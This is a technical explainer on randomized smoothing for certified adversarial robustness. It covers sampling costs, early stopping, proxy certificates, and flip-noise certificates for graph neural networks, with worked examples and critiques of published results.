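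False certificates are probably rarer than alpha allows. Even when the bound exceeds the true share, the certificate is false only if some change within the stated radius alters g's answer, and g is often more robust than the formula guarantees.

The certificate describes the ideal vote g, but a deployed system has to run PREDICT on each input it receives. This adds a second chance of error. PREDICT may also abstain, and an attacker can sometimes cause it to do so.

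### Why the radius has a ceiling

In general, no input can receive a radius above σΦ⁻¹(alpha^(1/n)), because alpha^(1/n) is the lower bound when all n copies vote for A. With alpha = 0.001, the radius depends on n as follows:

| Copies | Radius if 99% vote for A | Radius if all vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
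| 1,000,000 | 2.31σ | 4.35σ |
| no limit | 2.33σ | infinite |

The ceiling applies even if f returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. At σ = 0.5, increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling only from 1.91 to 2.17. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

The ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy against radius decline gradually and then drop straight to zero. Every image with a unanimous vote receives the same radius, so all these images lose certification together once the required radius exceeds it. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.60, so Sun and colleagues could certify no ImageNet images at radius 2.0 with that fixed noise level.

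Part of this drop comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound. The number of votes for a class among n samples can take only n + 1 values, so only n + 1 bounds are possible. Close to a unanimous vote, these bounds give widely spaced radii. For example, one dissenting vote among 100,000 lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. The largest possible bound is alpha^(1/n), so when the true share is above this value, the bound can never be too high and the procedure does not use its permitted error.

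Voráček uses up that error with a randomised bound. The defender draws a number W evenly between 0 and 1 and solves

P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) = alpha

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and a smaller W gives a higher bound. Voráček proves that no other valid bound excludes shares below the true one more often. For a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, W = 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ and W = 0.01 raises it to 4.07σ. In one unanimous vote out of a thousand, W falls below alpha and no share solves the equation, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. The error rate over many runs is still at most alpha, but a defender may be reluctant to rely on a radius that is large only because W happened to be small.

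### What the sampling costs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a ResNet-110 and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, using an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At the ImageNet rate, the 500 images they certified would take about 15 hours, and all 50,000 images in the validation set would take 64 days. PREDICT is much faster because it needs fewer noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and classified 65% of the images correctly.

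Sampling is still slow on newer hardware. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre card. They also used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and their ImageNet network was a vision transformer.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

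Many applications only require checking whether a prediction can be certified at one radius r. This means testing whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), which takes far fewer than 100,000 noisy copies for most inputs. If r = σ, the threshold is 84.1%, and a few dozen copies are enough to show that an input on which A gets only half the votes falls below it.

If the defender recomputes the Clopper-Pearson bound after every vote and stops when it crosses the threshold, the total chance of error can far exceed alpha over many checks, because each check has its own chance of error. Voráček replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each vote. With probability at least 1 − alpha, all of these intervals contain the true share, so the defender may stop at any time.

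In one construction, the defender updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and divides alpha among these checks. The k-th check gets an error probability of alpha/(k(k + 1)). These allowances, alpha/2, alpha/6, alpha/12 and so on, add up to alpha. Between checks, the last interval stays valid.

The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each possible share p, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. If the vote goes to A, a stake on A pays 1/p times its value. Otherwise, a stake against A pays 1/(1 − p) times its value. After t votes, H of them for A, the gambler bets a fraction (H + 0.5)/(t + 1) of the wealth on A and the rest against it.

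If p is the true share, the expected wealth never changes, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. The defender can therefore rule out any p at alpha = 0.001 once the wealth for that p reaches 1,000.

Suppose every vote goes to A and the defender wants to rule out p = 0.5. The first bet is even and leaves the wealth at 1. The next bets multiply it by 1.5, 1.67, 1.75 and so on, and after 13 votes it reaches about 1,270, which is enough to rule out 0.5. With a sample size fixed in advance, the defender would have needed 10 unanimous votes, so being able to stop at any time requires three extra votes here.

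Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies and gives each attempt a quarter of alpha. The average numbers of copies per CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 1, were:

| Radius to decide | Horváth and colleagues | Divided alpha | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
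| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting saved between 40% and 73% of the copies. The saving depends on the network, and it fell to between 17% and 47% when Voráček repeated the experiment with a retrained model.

Lin and colleagues timed the betting method against the standard procedure with 100,000 copies. The betting method took 1.2 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. For networks trained with noise, the two methods' certified accuracies differed by less than one percentage point at every listed radius.

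As with CERTIFY, the probability of a wrong certificate is at most alpha for each input. The defender learns only whether the input passes at r, not its exact radius. The running time also becomes unpredictable. If p_A is very close to the threshold, the procedure may need a huge number of noisy copies, so the defender should set a maximum and abstain on reaching it.

### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

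Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, avoids running the network on noisy copies at all.

1. Run the network once on the unaltered input, and compute how fast its last internal features change with each pixel.
2. Assume that the features respond to noise in a straight line. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian logits, with a mean and spread that a formula gives. The spread also includes an allowance for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
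3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of class probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the "Laplace bridge".
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often A has the highest probability, and compute the lower bound and radius as in CERTIFY.

Drawing a list takes far less computation than running a network. Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The largest speedup was on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, where a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9, making it 494 times faster.

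The method loses the guarantee, though, because the Clopper-Pearson bound in step 4 covers the error from drawing a finite number of lists but not the difference between these artificial votes and the votes f would cast on real noisy copies. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution of class probabilities implied by the Gaussian logits if the spread of the logits is small. Their bound contains a constant of unknown size and leaves out the error from the straight-line assumption in step 2. That assumption is reasonable for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

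Their results suggest that the difference is very large. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they tested a ResNet-110 trained without noise. Counting real votes certified 0.8% of the images at radius 0.5, while the Laplace bridge certified 81.1%. Certifying that radius at this noise level requires a vote share of at least 84.1%. If the two tests used the same network, as the description of the training implies, the bridge overestimated the vote share for about 80% of the images.

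The radius formula applies only to the votes of f on noisy copies, so the radii that Lin and colleagues report are unproven estimates. Their paper nevertheless presents the higher figure as better certified accuracy without noisy training. The method may be useful for quickly ranking inputs by likely robustness, with CERTIFY as the final check.

### Approving inputs with a proxy

A third approach keeps a provable guarantee, but one that holds on average over inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the second batch of noisy copies in CERTIFY with a single copy. The method, ProxC, accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class on that copy exceeds a threshold.

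To set the threshold, the defender runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those the system will receive. The proxy can falsely approve only inputs that the full certificate rejects, so the defender chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves sufficiently few of them. This technique, called conformal risk control, keeps the average error on future inputs below a chosen level, here 5%.

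An attacker may shift an input to get it approved, so attacked inputs need an extra margin. The worst-case argument behind the radius formula bounds how much a shift can raise the approval rate. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, a shift can raise a rate of 1.6% to at most 5%, so the defender calibrates to 1.6%. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may then approve at most seven that the full certificate rejects. At a radius of 0.5, the defender must calibrate to 0.41%, which requires at least 244 inputs.

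On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the full certificate used 2,000 network runs per image and certified 70.1% of images. The proxy used 51 runs, 39 times fewer, and approved 56.1%. Fifty of those runs were used to choose the class. The gap widened at larger radii. At 0.5, the proxy approved 29.0%, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate. At 0.75, the calibration failed.

The defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, this cut the average number of runs by a factor of 2.4, to 829, and 72.4% of images passed. The full certificate alone passes 70.1%, and the remaining 2.3% of images are ones that the proxy approved but the full certificate would have rejected. At a radius of 0.5, the number of runs falls by a factor of only 1.3.

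CERTIFY with alpha = 0.001 limits the error for each input separately. The proxy, ProxC, instead guarantees that, averaged over future inputs, calibration sets and noise, at most 5% of inputs will both be approved and change class under attack, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of input if it is lower for others.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this unevenness on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12. The full certificate rejected about 12% of the approved images of cats and deer, compared with 3.8% of those of ships. An attacker who can choose which image to submit could target the classes with the most errors. The guarantee also no longer holds if future inputs stop resembling the calibration set. The researchers suggest using the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

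At small radii, early stopping may be nearly as fast as the proxy without weakening the guarantee. A radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5 requires a vote share of only 61%, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to prove that share by the betting method with alpha = 0.001. Adding the 50 copies used to choose the class brings the total to 69 runs, compared with 51 for the proxy. Inputs with divided votes take longer. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave combining their proxy with early stopping to future work.

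### Choosing the number of copies

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the wanted radius R to σ. To certify R at all, even with a unanimous vote, the defender needs

n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(Φ(R/σ))

With alpha = 0.001, this gives the minimum in the third column. The last two columns give the share of the sampled votes that A must win for CERTIFY to return R.

| R | True share needed | Minimum n | Votes for A out of 10,000 | Votes for A out of 100,000 |
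|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 84.1% | 40 | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 301 | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 5,114 | 99.97% | 99.90% |
| 4σ | 99.997% | about 218,000 | impossible | impossible |

The minimum number of copies is enough only if the vote is unanimous. For R = 2σ, allowing one dissenting vote takes at least 402 copies. With 402 copies, an input with a true share of 99.9% passes about 94% of the time. An input with a true share of 99% needs about 2,000 copies to pass about 90% of the time, and one with 98% needs about 54,000.

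For radii up to 2σ, 10,000 copies are usually enough. Using ten times as many would certify only the additional inputs whose vote share lies between 97.9% and 98.2% at 2σ, or between 84.5% and 85.3% at 1σ. For radii near 3σ, 100,000 copies are worth the time. For larger radii, the defender should raise σ and retrain f, because extra copies increase the largest certifiable radius very slowly. If only one radius matters, the defender can use these numbers of copies as the maximum for a procedure that stops early.

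## Adding noise to edges and node features

PREDICT and CERTIFY only count votes, so they work on graphs unchanged, but the noise has to be different because each entry of the adjacency matrix A is either 0 or 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 might turn an edge into 0.83 and a missing edge into −0.27, neither of which is a valid entry. A GNN that treated such numbers as edge weights would have to pass messages between all pairs of nodes.

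Random flips avoid this problem. The noise deletes each existing edge with probability p_minus and adds each absent edge with probability p_plus, all independently. It can flip entries of the feature matrix X in the same way if they are also 0 or 1, as in Cora, where they mark which words appear in a paper.

### Flips compared with rounded Gaussian noise

A defender could still use the Gaussian formula if the base classifier f first rounded every noisy entry to 0 or 1. For σ = 0.5, rounding flips each entry with probability 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9%, so the rest of f receives a graph with about 15.9% of its entries flipped. Changing r entries moves the input by √r in l2 distance, so an l2 radius of R covers any change of fewer than R² entries.

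*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) proves that analysing the same vote directly as random flips never gives a smaller radius. The Gaussian formula can give a smaller one because it must also hold for classifiers that use the unrounded numbers, which f cannot do. Suppose A gets 95% of the votes and the attacker changes one entry. The Gaussian formula then gives a lower bound of 36% on A's share, while the calculation for flips gives 73.5%.

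On handwritten digits with every pixel set to black or white, the same network had an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels by the flip calculation and 1.80 by the Gaussian formula. At four changed pixels, its certified accuracy was 52.4% and 11.9%, respectively. A network that Lee and colleagues trained and certified with unrounded Gaussian noise reached an average radius of 2.38 pixels.

### The recipe for discrete noise

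Lee and colleagues' calculation works for any noise with a countable set of outcomes. Let x be the original input and x̃ the attacked one.

1. For every possible outcome z, divide the probability that the noise turns x into z by the probability that it turns x̃ into z.
2. Put all outcomes with the same ratio into one group.
3. Give class A the group with the highest ratio, then the next highest, and so on until A holds a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The last group usually has to be split.
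4. Add up the share of the noisy copies of x̃ that fall in A's groups. No classifier with the vote share p_A can give A less than this.

If the result is above one half for every x̃ that the threat model allows, the prediction is certified. This is the Neyman-Pearson argument from the Gaussian proof, with the ratio inverted so that the highest values come first. Splitting a group corresponds to a worst-case classifier that returns A at random on part of it.

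The bound can be far below a particular network's true robustness. For the black-and-white digits, Lee and colleagues checked every possible change of one or two pixels. With one pixel changed, 95.4% of the images were classified correctly whatever the change, and the certificate guaranteed this for 92.1%. With two, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%.

The same comparison is possible for a decision tree that uses each feature at most once, because an efficient algorithm can find the tree's true worst case. On molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, the recipe's bound on the vote share was on average 0.36 too low when one feature changed and 0.40 too low when two changed.

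### Equal flips on a citation graph

Wang and colleagues use the recipe for GNNs with p_minus equal to p_plus, so every pair of nodes is equally likely to flip. They also prove that the certificate is tight. For any attack with more changes than the certificate covers, they construct a base classifier that has the measured vote shares but makes A lose or tie after the attack. This classifier returns A on the groups with the highest ratios and the runner-up on those with the lowest, until both classes have their measured shares.

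Their main experiment smoothed a GCN on Cora with a flip probability of 0.3 and 50,000 noisy copies for each of 100 test papers. The middle column below gives the vote share that the recipe requires if a single rival gets all the other votes:

| Changed edges | Vote share needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.1% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 50% |
| 15 | 99.94% | 49% |

These figures assume a narrow threat model: for each test paper, the attacker may change only that paper's own connections. The certificates do not cover edits elsewhere in the graph, such as deleting edge 1–2 in the earlier four-node example, which changed the label of node 3.

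The noise, too, affects only the test paper's connections. Flipping 30% of its possible connections gives the paper about 810 random neighbours, while the average paper in Cora has four real ones. If a class still gets 99.94% of the votes under so much noise, the prediction probably depends very little on the citations.

When the flip probability is one half, each possible edge appears in about half of the noisy copies, whether or not it was in the original graph. Changing an edge therefore has no effect on the vote, and Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy stayed the same however many edges the attacker changed. But the noisy edges also carry no information about the labels, so the GNN can use only the node features.

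A defender could get the same unlimited radius by ignoring the edges. Certified accuracy against edge changes is therefore useful only if it exceeds the ordinary accuracy of a classifier that uses the node features alone.

A similar check casts doubt on a result for classifying whole graphs. On MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds in two classes, Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 45% at 5 and 10 changed edges, and 40% at 15. A classifier that always predicts the more common class would be right for at least half of the compounds, however many edges were changed.

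### Why equal flips ruin a sparse graph

If the attacker may change any pair of nodes, the noise has to cover the whole graph. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Flipping 1% of the entries in its adjacency matrix A adds about 79,000 ones. Since A records each edge twice, that is about 39,000 new edges. Each paper had about six neighbours on average and gains about 28 random ones, so about five out of six edges in the noisy graph are random.

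Such a low flip probability also gives very weak certificates. At 1%, certifying even a single change requires a vote share of 99.5%. More noise would strengthen the certificates but destroy what is left of the graph.

Bojchevski and colleagues solve this by choosing p_minus and p_plus separately. Cora-ML has fewer than 8,000 edges that the noise could delete, but almost 4 million absent ones that it could add. The defender can therefore set p_minus high and p_plus very low, so that the noisy graph keeps many of its real edges and gains few false ones.

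### Counting only the changed entries

Suppose the attacker adds r_a edges and deletes r_d. Every other pair of nodes is the same in the original and attacked graphs, so any noisy outcome for those pairs is equally likely under both. These probabilities cancel in the ratio, whatever the size of the graph.

What matters is q, the number of changed entries that the noise flips in a copy of the original graph. It can take any value from 0 to r_a + r_d, so there are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups. The ratio for a group is

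ratio(q) = (p_plus / (1 − p_minus))^(q − r_d) · (p_minus / (1 − p_plus))^(q − r_a)

When p_minus + p_plus is below 1, the ratio falls as q rises, so the recipe can fill the groups in the order q = 0, 1, 2 and so on without sorting them. If the two probabilities add to exactly 1, for example when both are one half, the ratio is always 1 and the noisy edges carry no information about the original ones.

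The recipe also needs the probability of each group. In copies of the original graph, q counts the successes in r_a coin tosses that succeed with probability p_plus and r_d tosses that succeed with probability p_minus. A sum of independent tosses with unequal probabilities has a Poisson-binomial distribution. With two kinds of toss, it is the sum of two binomial counts:

P(q) = Σ P(Binomial(r_a, p_plus) = i) · P(Binomial(r_d, p_minus) = q − i), summed over i

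The same formula applies to copies of the attacked graph, with 1 − p_minus replacing p_plus and 1 − p_plus replacing p_minus.

This grouping made the calculation much faster. Lee and colleagues had grouped outcomes by their distance from both inputs, counted over all coordinates. For ImageNet photographs, their calculation took about four days for each noise level and radius, although the result could be reused for any image or model. Bojchevski and colleagues got the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds.

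The method also extends to features with more than two values, such as the type of an atom. If every value has the same probability of flipping, changing r features produces 2r + 1 groups, because each noisy feature can match the original value, the attacked value or neither.

### A worked example

Let p_minus = 0.6, p_plus = 0.01 and p_A = 0.9, and suppose the attacker deletes one edge. That edge is present in 40% of the noisy copies of the original graph but in only 1% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph, a ratio of 40. It is absent from 60% of the original graph's copies and 99% of the attacked graph's copies, a ratio of 0.61.

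The recipe first assigns A all the copies that contain the edge, which supply 40 of its 90 percentage points. The other 50 points come from copies without the edge. On the attacked graph, the 40 points shrink to 1 and the 50 points grow to 50 × 0.99/0.6 = 82.5, so A keeps at least 83.5% of the votes.

Following the rivals' votes gives the same answer more quickly. The rivals hold 10% of the votes, and in the worst case these all come from copies without the edge, so they grow by a factor of 0.99/0.6 = 1.65. Every further deletion multiplies them by 1.65 again. After r deletions, for r up to 4, A's share is at least

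1 − 0.1 × 1.65^r

This gives 0.728 for two deletions, 0.551 for three and 0.259 for four, so the certificate covers three.

Suppose the attacker adds an edge instead. That edge is absent from 99% of the noisy copies of the original graph and from 60% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all of A's votes come from copies without the edge, and A's share falls to 0.9/1.65 = 0.545. Adding a second edge lowers it to 0.331, so the certificate covers only one added edge.

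Deleting an edge multiplies the rivals' 10% by 1.65, while adding one divides A's 90% by the same factor. The effects differ because the noisy copies cover deletions much better than additions. The noise deletes 60% of the edges, so most copies lack any given edge, and the count already includes f's outputs on them. An edge that the attacker might add appears in only 1% of the copies, so the count contains almost no evidence of how f classifies graphs with that edge.

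If the attacker adds one edge and deletes another, there are three groups:

| Changed entries that flip (q) | Copies of the original graph | Copies of the attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 0.6% | 66 |
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 39.6% | 0.015 |

A gets all of the first group and 50.4 points of the second. On the attacked graph, these add up to 0.6 + 50.4 = 51.0%, so the certificate narrowly covers this attack. With one addition and two deletions, A's share could fall to 44.9%.

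To set one limit on the total number of edits, a defender has to check every combination of additions and deletions. In this example, any single edit is safe but two additions are not, so the certified radius for total edits is 1.

Certifying more additions quickly requires a nearly unanimous vote:

| Number of edits | Vote share needed if all are deletions | Vote share needed if all are additions |
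|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 99.95% |

A p_plus of 0.01 suits the features of a paper or the edges of a small molecule, but not the edges of a large graph. In one experiment on the edges of Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues used p_plus = 0.00002 and p_minus = 0.4. This noise adds about 79 edges to each copy and deletes about 3,200.

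With these settings, an edge that the attacker adds survives in 60% of the noisy copies, which is enough to decide the vote, but it appears in only 2 out of 100,000 noisy copies of the original graph. Under the recipe, certifying one addition therefore requires a vote share of 99.998%. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same vote, the lower bound on the vote share would be only 99.995% at a failure probability of 0.01. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million copies.

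### Measured radii for features and edges

Separate flip probabilities greatly enlarged the certified radii for node features. Bojchevski and colleagues smoothed a GCN on Cora-ML, where each paper has about 51 of 2,879 possible words. They measured the largest certified number of deleted words and of added words, averaged over all papers:

| p_minus | p_plus | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
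| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |

When the noise added and deleted words with the same probability, 0.1 was the largest value that left the accuracy reasonable, and it adds about 283 random words to a paper that has 51. The settings in the second row add about 28 words and delete about 30. Raising p_minus to 0.8 also increases the radius for additions, because the noise deletes more of the words that an attacker might add.

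The averages include papers that the GCN classifies wrongly, so they do not measure certified accuracy. The noise does not seem to have harmed ordinary accuracy. Moderate feature noise improved it, probably by acting like dropout, which hides random parts of the input during training.

Noise on the edges lowered accuracy, and the certificates against edge changes were weaker, especially for additions. Bojchevski and colleagues explain that most papers have few neighbours, so a few new links to papers of another class can outweigh them. This is a real weakness of GNNs, but the worked example shows that the method also makes certification harder. With p_minus below one half and a tiny p_plus, even a GNN that ignored added edges would need an almost unanimous vote to get a certificate.

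The robustness ranking of three GNN architectures depended on whether the attack changed features or edges. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to feature changes and the least robust to edge changes. APPNP, which spreads predictions along the edges in many small steps, was the most robust to edge changes. Bojchevski and colleagues judged that none of the three was "really robust".

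Sampling took most of the computing time. Certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per paper. Since one run of a GNN labels every node, each noisy graph gives one vote for each node. The certificate depends only on the vote share and the flip probabilities, so papers with the same vote count need only one calculation.

At the time, certificates that rely on a GNN's internals existed for only a few architectures, and only for node classification. The smoothing certificate also covers graph classification. On the small molecules of MUTAG, Bojchevski and colleagues could use p_plus = 0.2 and certified a high proportion of the graphs.

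### Noise that only deletes

The defender can set p_plus to 0, so that the noise only deletes. The recipe then reduces to two short formulas. Suppose the attacker deletes r_d edges. Copies of the attacked graph can never contain them, and a copy of the original graph lacks all of them with probability p_minus^r_d. In the worst case, the rivals' votes all come from such copies. A's share is then at least

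1 − (1 − p_A) / p_minus^r_d

If the attacker adds r_a edges instead, copies of the original graph never contain them. The vote therefore gives no evidence about any graph in which even one of them survives, and in the worst case A loses all such copies. The noise deletes every added edge with probability p_minus^r_a, which leaves A with at least

p_A · p_minus^r_a

With p_A = 0.9 and p_minus = 0.8, the certificate covers seven deletions but only two additions. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate could not cover more than three additions, because 0.8⁴ is below one half. In the experiment on word features, this noise gave an average radius of 18.66 for deletions, the largest of any setting, but only 2.14 for additions.

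Deletion certificates can still help against an attacker who adds edges. The defender may observe only a graph that already contains the added edges, and deleting them would recover the clean graph. If the observed graph has a certificate for ten deletions and the attacker added at most ten edges, the trained model would give the same answer on the clean graph. However, the attacker may be able to split the vote so that the observed graph gets no certificate.

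### Separate budgets for edges and features

An attacker may change both edges and features. The simplest certificate joins A and X into one list of entries, so edges and features must share the same flip probabilities and limits on edits. Bojchevski and colleagues give each matrix its own flip probabilities and limits on additions and deletions.

The noise on A is independent of the noise on X, so a joint group consists of one group for the edges and one for the features. Its probability is the product of their probabilities, and its ratio is the product of their ratios. The number of joint groups is

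(edge additions + edge deletions + 1) · (feature additions + feature deletions + 1)

For example, limits of two edge deletions and ten word deletions give 3 × 11 = 33 groups. The joint ratios no longer follow a simple order, so the defender has to sort them.

In the Cora-ML experiment, p_minus was 0.4 for edges and 0.6 for words, and p_plus was 0.00002 for both. With p_A = 0.9, deleting one edge can multiply the other classes' 10% share of the vote by up to 2.5, and deleting one word can multiply it by up to 1.67. After both deletions, their share is at most 42%, so class A keeps its majority. Deleting a second word could raise their share to 69%. The measured certificates were slightly weaker than those for changes to edges alone or words alone, and additions were again especially hard to certify.

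### Training the GNN on noisy graphs

As with images, the network has to learn from inputs like those it will classify. Bojchevski and colleagues flipped edges and features at random during training, with the same probabilities they used for certification. They certified more nodes with networks trained on noisy graphs than with networks trained on the clean graph.

They also trained the GNN for the vote itself by averaging its predictions over several noisy graphs before computing the loss, as Salman and colleagues had done for images. On Cora-ML, averaging over 5 to 100 graphs gave no improvement over using one. This may be because one flipped edge can alter the predictions for many nodes, whereas noise on an image affects only that image.

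SmoothAdv's attacks are difficult to add to the training because an edge, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Bojchevski and colleagues left finding suitable attacks to future work.

### Aggregation that resists false neighbours

The vote share also rises if random extra edges have less effect on the GNN. Most GNNs sum or average the messages from a node's neighbours, so a single extreme value can shift the result by any amount. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) replaces the average with a "Soft Medoid".

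The medoid of a set of points is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The Soft Medoid is a weighted average of all the points, where the weight of a point is proportional to

exp(−(total distance to the other points) / T)

A low temperature T gives nearly all the weight to the medoid, and a very high T gives the ordinary average. Suppose a node receives the values 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker adds a neighbour with the value 100. The average rises from 2 to 26.5. With T = 1 and equal edge weights, the Soft Medoid rises only from 2 to 2.4, because the false neighbour is so far from the others that its weight is almost zero.

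Geisler and colleagues prove that an attacker must control at least half of the total weight to move the Soft Medoid's output arbitrarily far. This protects a node with many neighbours better than a node with two. They therefore combine the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, a preprocessing step that also links each node to nodes further away.

Certifying edge changes on Cora ML with the method of Bojchevski and colleagues, they measured these average radii over the correctly classified papers:

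| Network | Additions | Deletions | Accuracy without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| GCN with graph diffusion | 0.25 | 5.25 | 83.5% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

At T = 1, the radius for additions more than doubles, and accuracy is the same as for the plain GCN. Reducing T to 0.2 increases the radius further but lowers accuracy by more than five points. Even then, the certificate covers less than one added edge per paper on average.

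Three defences from earlier papers did worse than the undefended GCN. The one that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features had an average radius of 0.02 for additions.

The Soft Medoid has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. With diffusion, a pass through the training data took 211 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the plain GCN. Models that were more robust to edge changes also tended to be less robust to feature changes. Other methods change the input rather than the network. *AuditVotes* (2025), for example, cleans the noisy graphs before the GNN classifies them.

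### Smoothing without labels

Some GNNs learn from graphs without labels. Graph contrastive learning makes two randomly altered versions of each node's surroundings and trains an encoder to turn each version into a list of numbers, called a representation. The encoder learns to give similar representations to versions of the same node and different ones to versions of different nodes. A small classifier can then learn from these representations with only a few labels.

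*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness by similarity, because contrastive learning has no classes to vote on. An attack fails if the node's new representation is still closer to a matching example than to any non-matching one. A formula converts the similarity into a probability, which replaces the vote share. The noise only deletes edges, because adding them would overwhelm a large sparse graph. The method also assumes that the attacker only adds edges. Lin and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to a classifier that uses the representations.

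They report a certified accuracy of 43.96% on OGB-arxiv, a large citation graph, when the attacker may add up to ten edges. An ordinary vote with deletion-only noise can certify against ten additions only if p_minus¹⁰ exceeds one half, which means deleting more than 93% of the edges. If the same limit applies to their method, the encoder receives fewer than one in fifteen edges, so most of the accuracy would have to come from the papers' own features.

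The paper's text describes the noise parameter β as the probability of dropping an edge, but in the noise formula it is the probability of keeping one. Anyone reproducing the result also has to work out which definition was used.

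## Using the graph's structure to certify more

The certificate for random flips uses only the vote share and the flip probabilities, so it must hold even for a base classifier f in which any edit can affect any node's prediction. Real GNNs and attackers are more limited. After k rounds of message passing, a node's prediction depends only on nodes within k steps of it. An attacker on a social network usually controls only a few accounts. And an attacker who wants many wrong predictions has to get them all from one altered graph. Each of these limits lets a defender certify larger changes. The methods below cover evasion only.

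### Intercepting the attacker's messages

Flip certificates are far too weak against an attacker who takes over a few nodes and can rewrite all their features. On Cora-ML, they covered changes to only a fraction of one paper's words.

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, block the attacker's messages at random. They first published the method in 2022. To make each noisy copy, the defender does two things:

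1. Delete each edge with probability p_minus.
2. Blank each node with probability p_blank, replacing all its features with a fixed placeholder that the network learns in training.

Let Δ be the probability that at least one message from an attacked node reaches the target, the node whose label the defender wants to protect. The attack can change each class's share of the vote by at most Δ.

The proof applies the same random deletions and blankings to the original graph and the attacked one. If no attacked message reaches the target, its prediction depends on identical data in both copies, so f gives the same answer. The votes can differ only in the remaining pairs, a fraction Δ of the total.

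The leading class A therefore stays ahead of the runner-up B as long as

p_A − Δ > p_B + Δ

Suppose a GNN uses one round of message passing, with p_minus = 0.6 and p_blank = 0.5, and the attacker controls one neighbour of the target. The neighbour's message arrives only if the edge survives and the features are not blank, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If A has 75% of the votes, it keeps at least 55% however the attacker changes that neighbour's features.

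With more rounds, a message can travel along any path of at most k edges, and it needs every edge on the path to survive. For an attacked node w other than the target, the chance that its message arrives is

Δ_w = (1 − p_blank) · (1 − Π (1 − (1 − p_minus)^L))

The product runs over all paths of at most k edges from w to the target that visit no node twice, and L is the number of edges on the path. For two rounds and the same noise, this gives:

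| Attacked node | Chance that its message arrives |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 50% |
| A neighbour | 20% |
| A neighbour that shares one other neighbour with the target | 24.8% |
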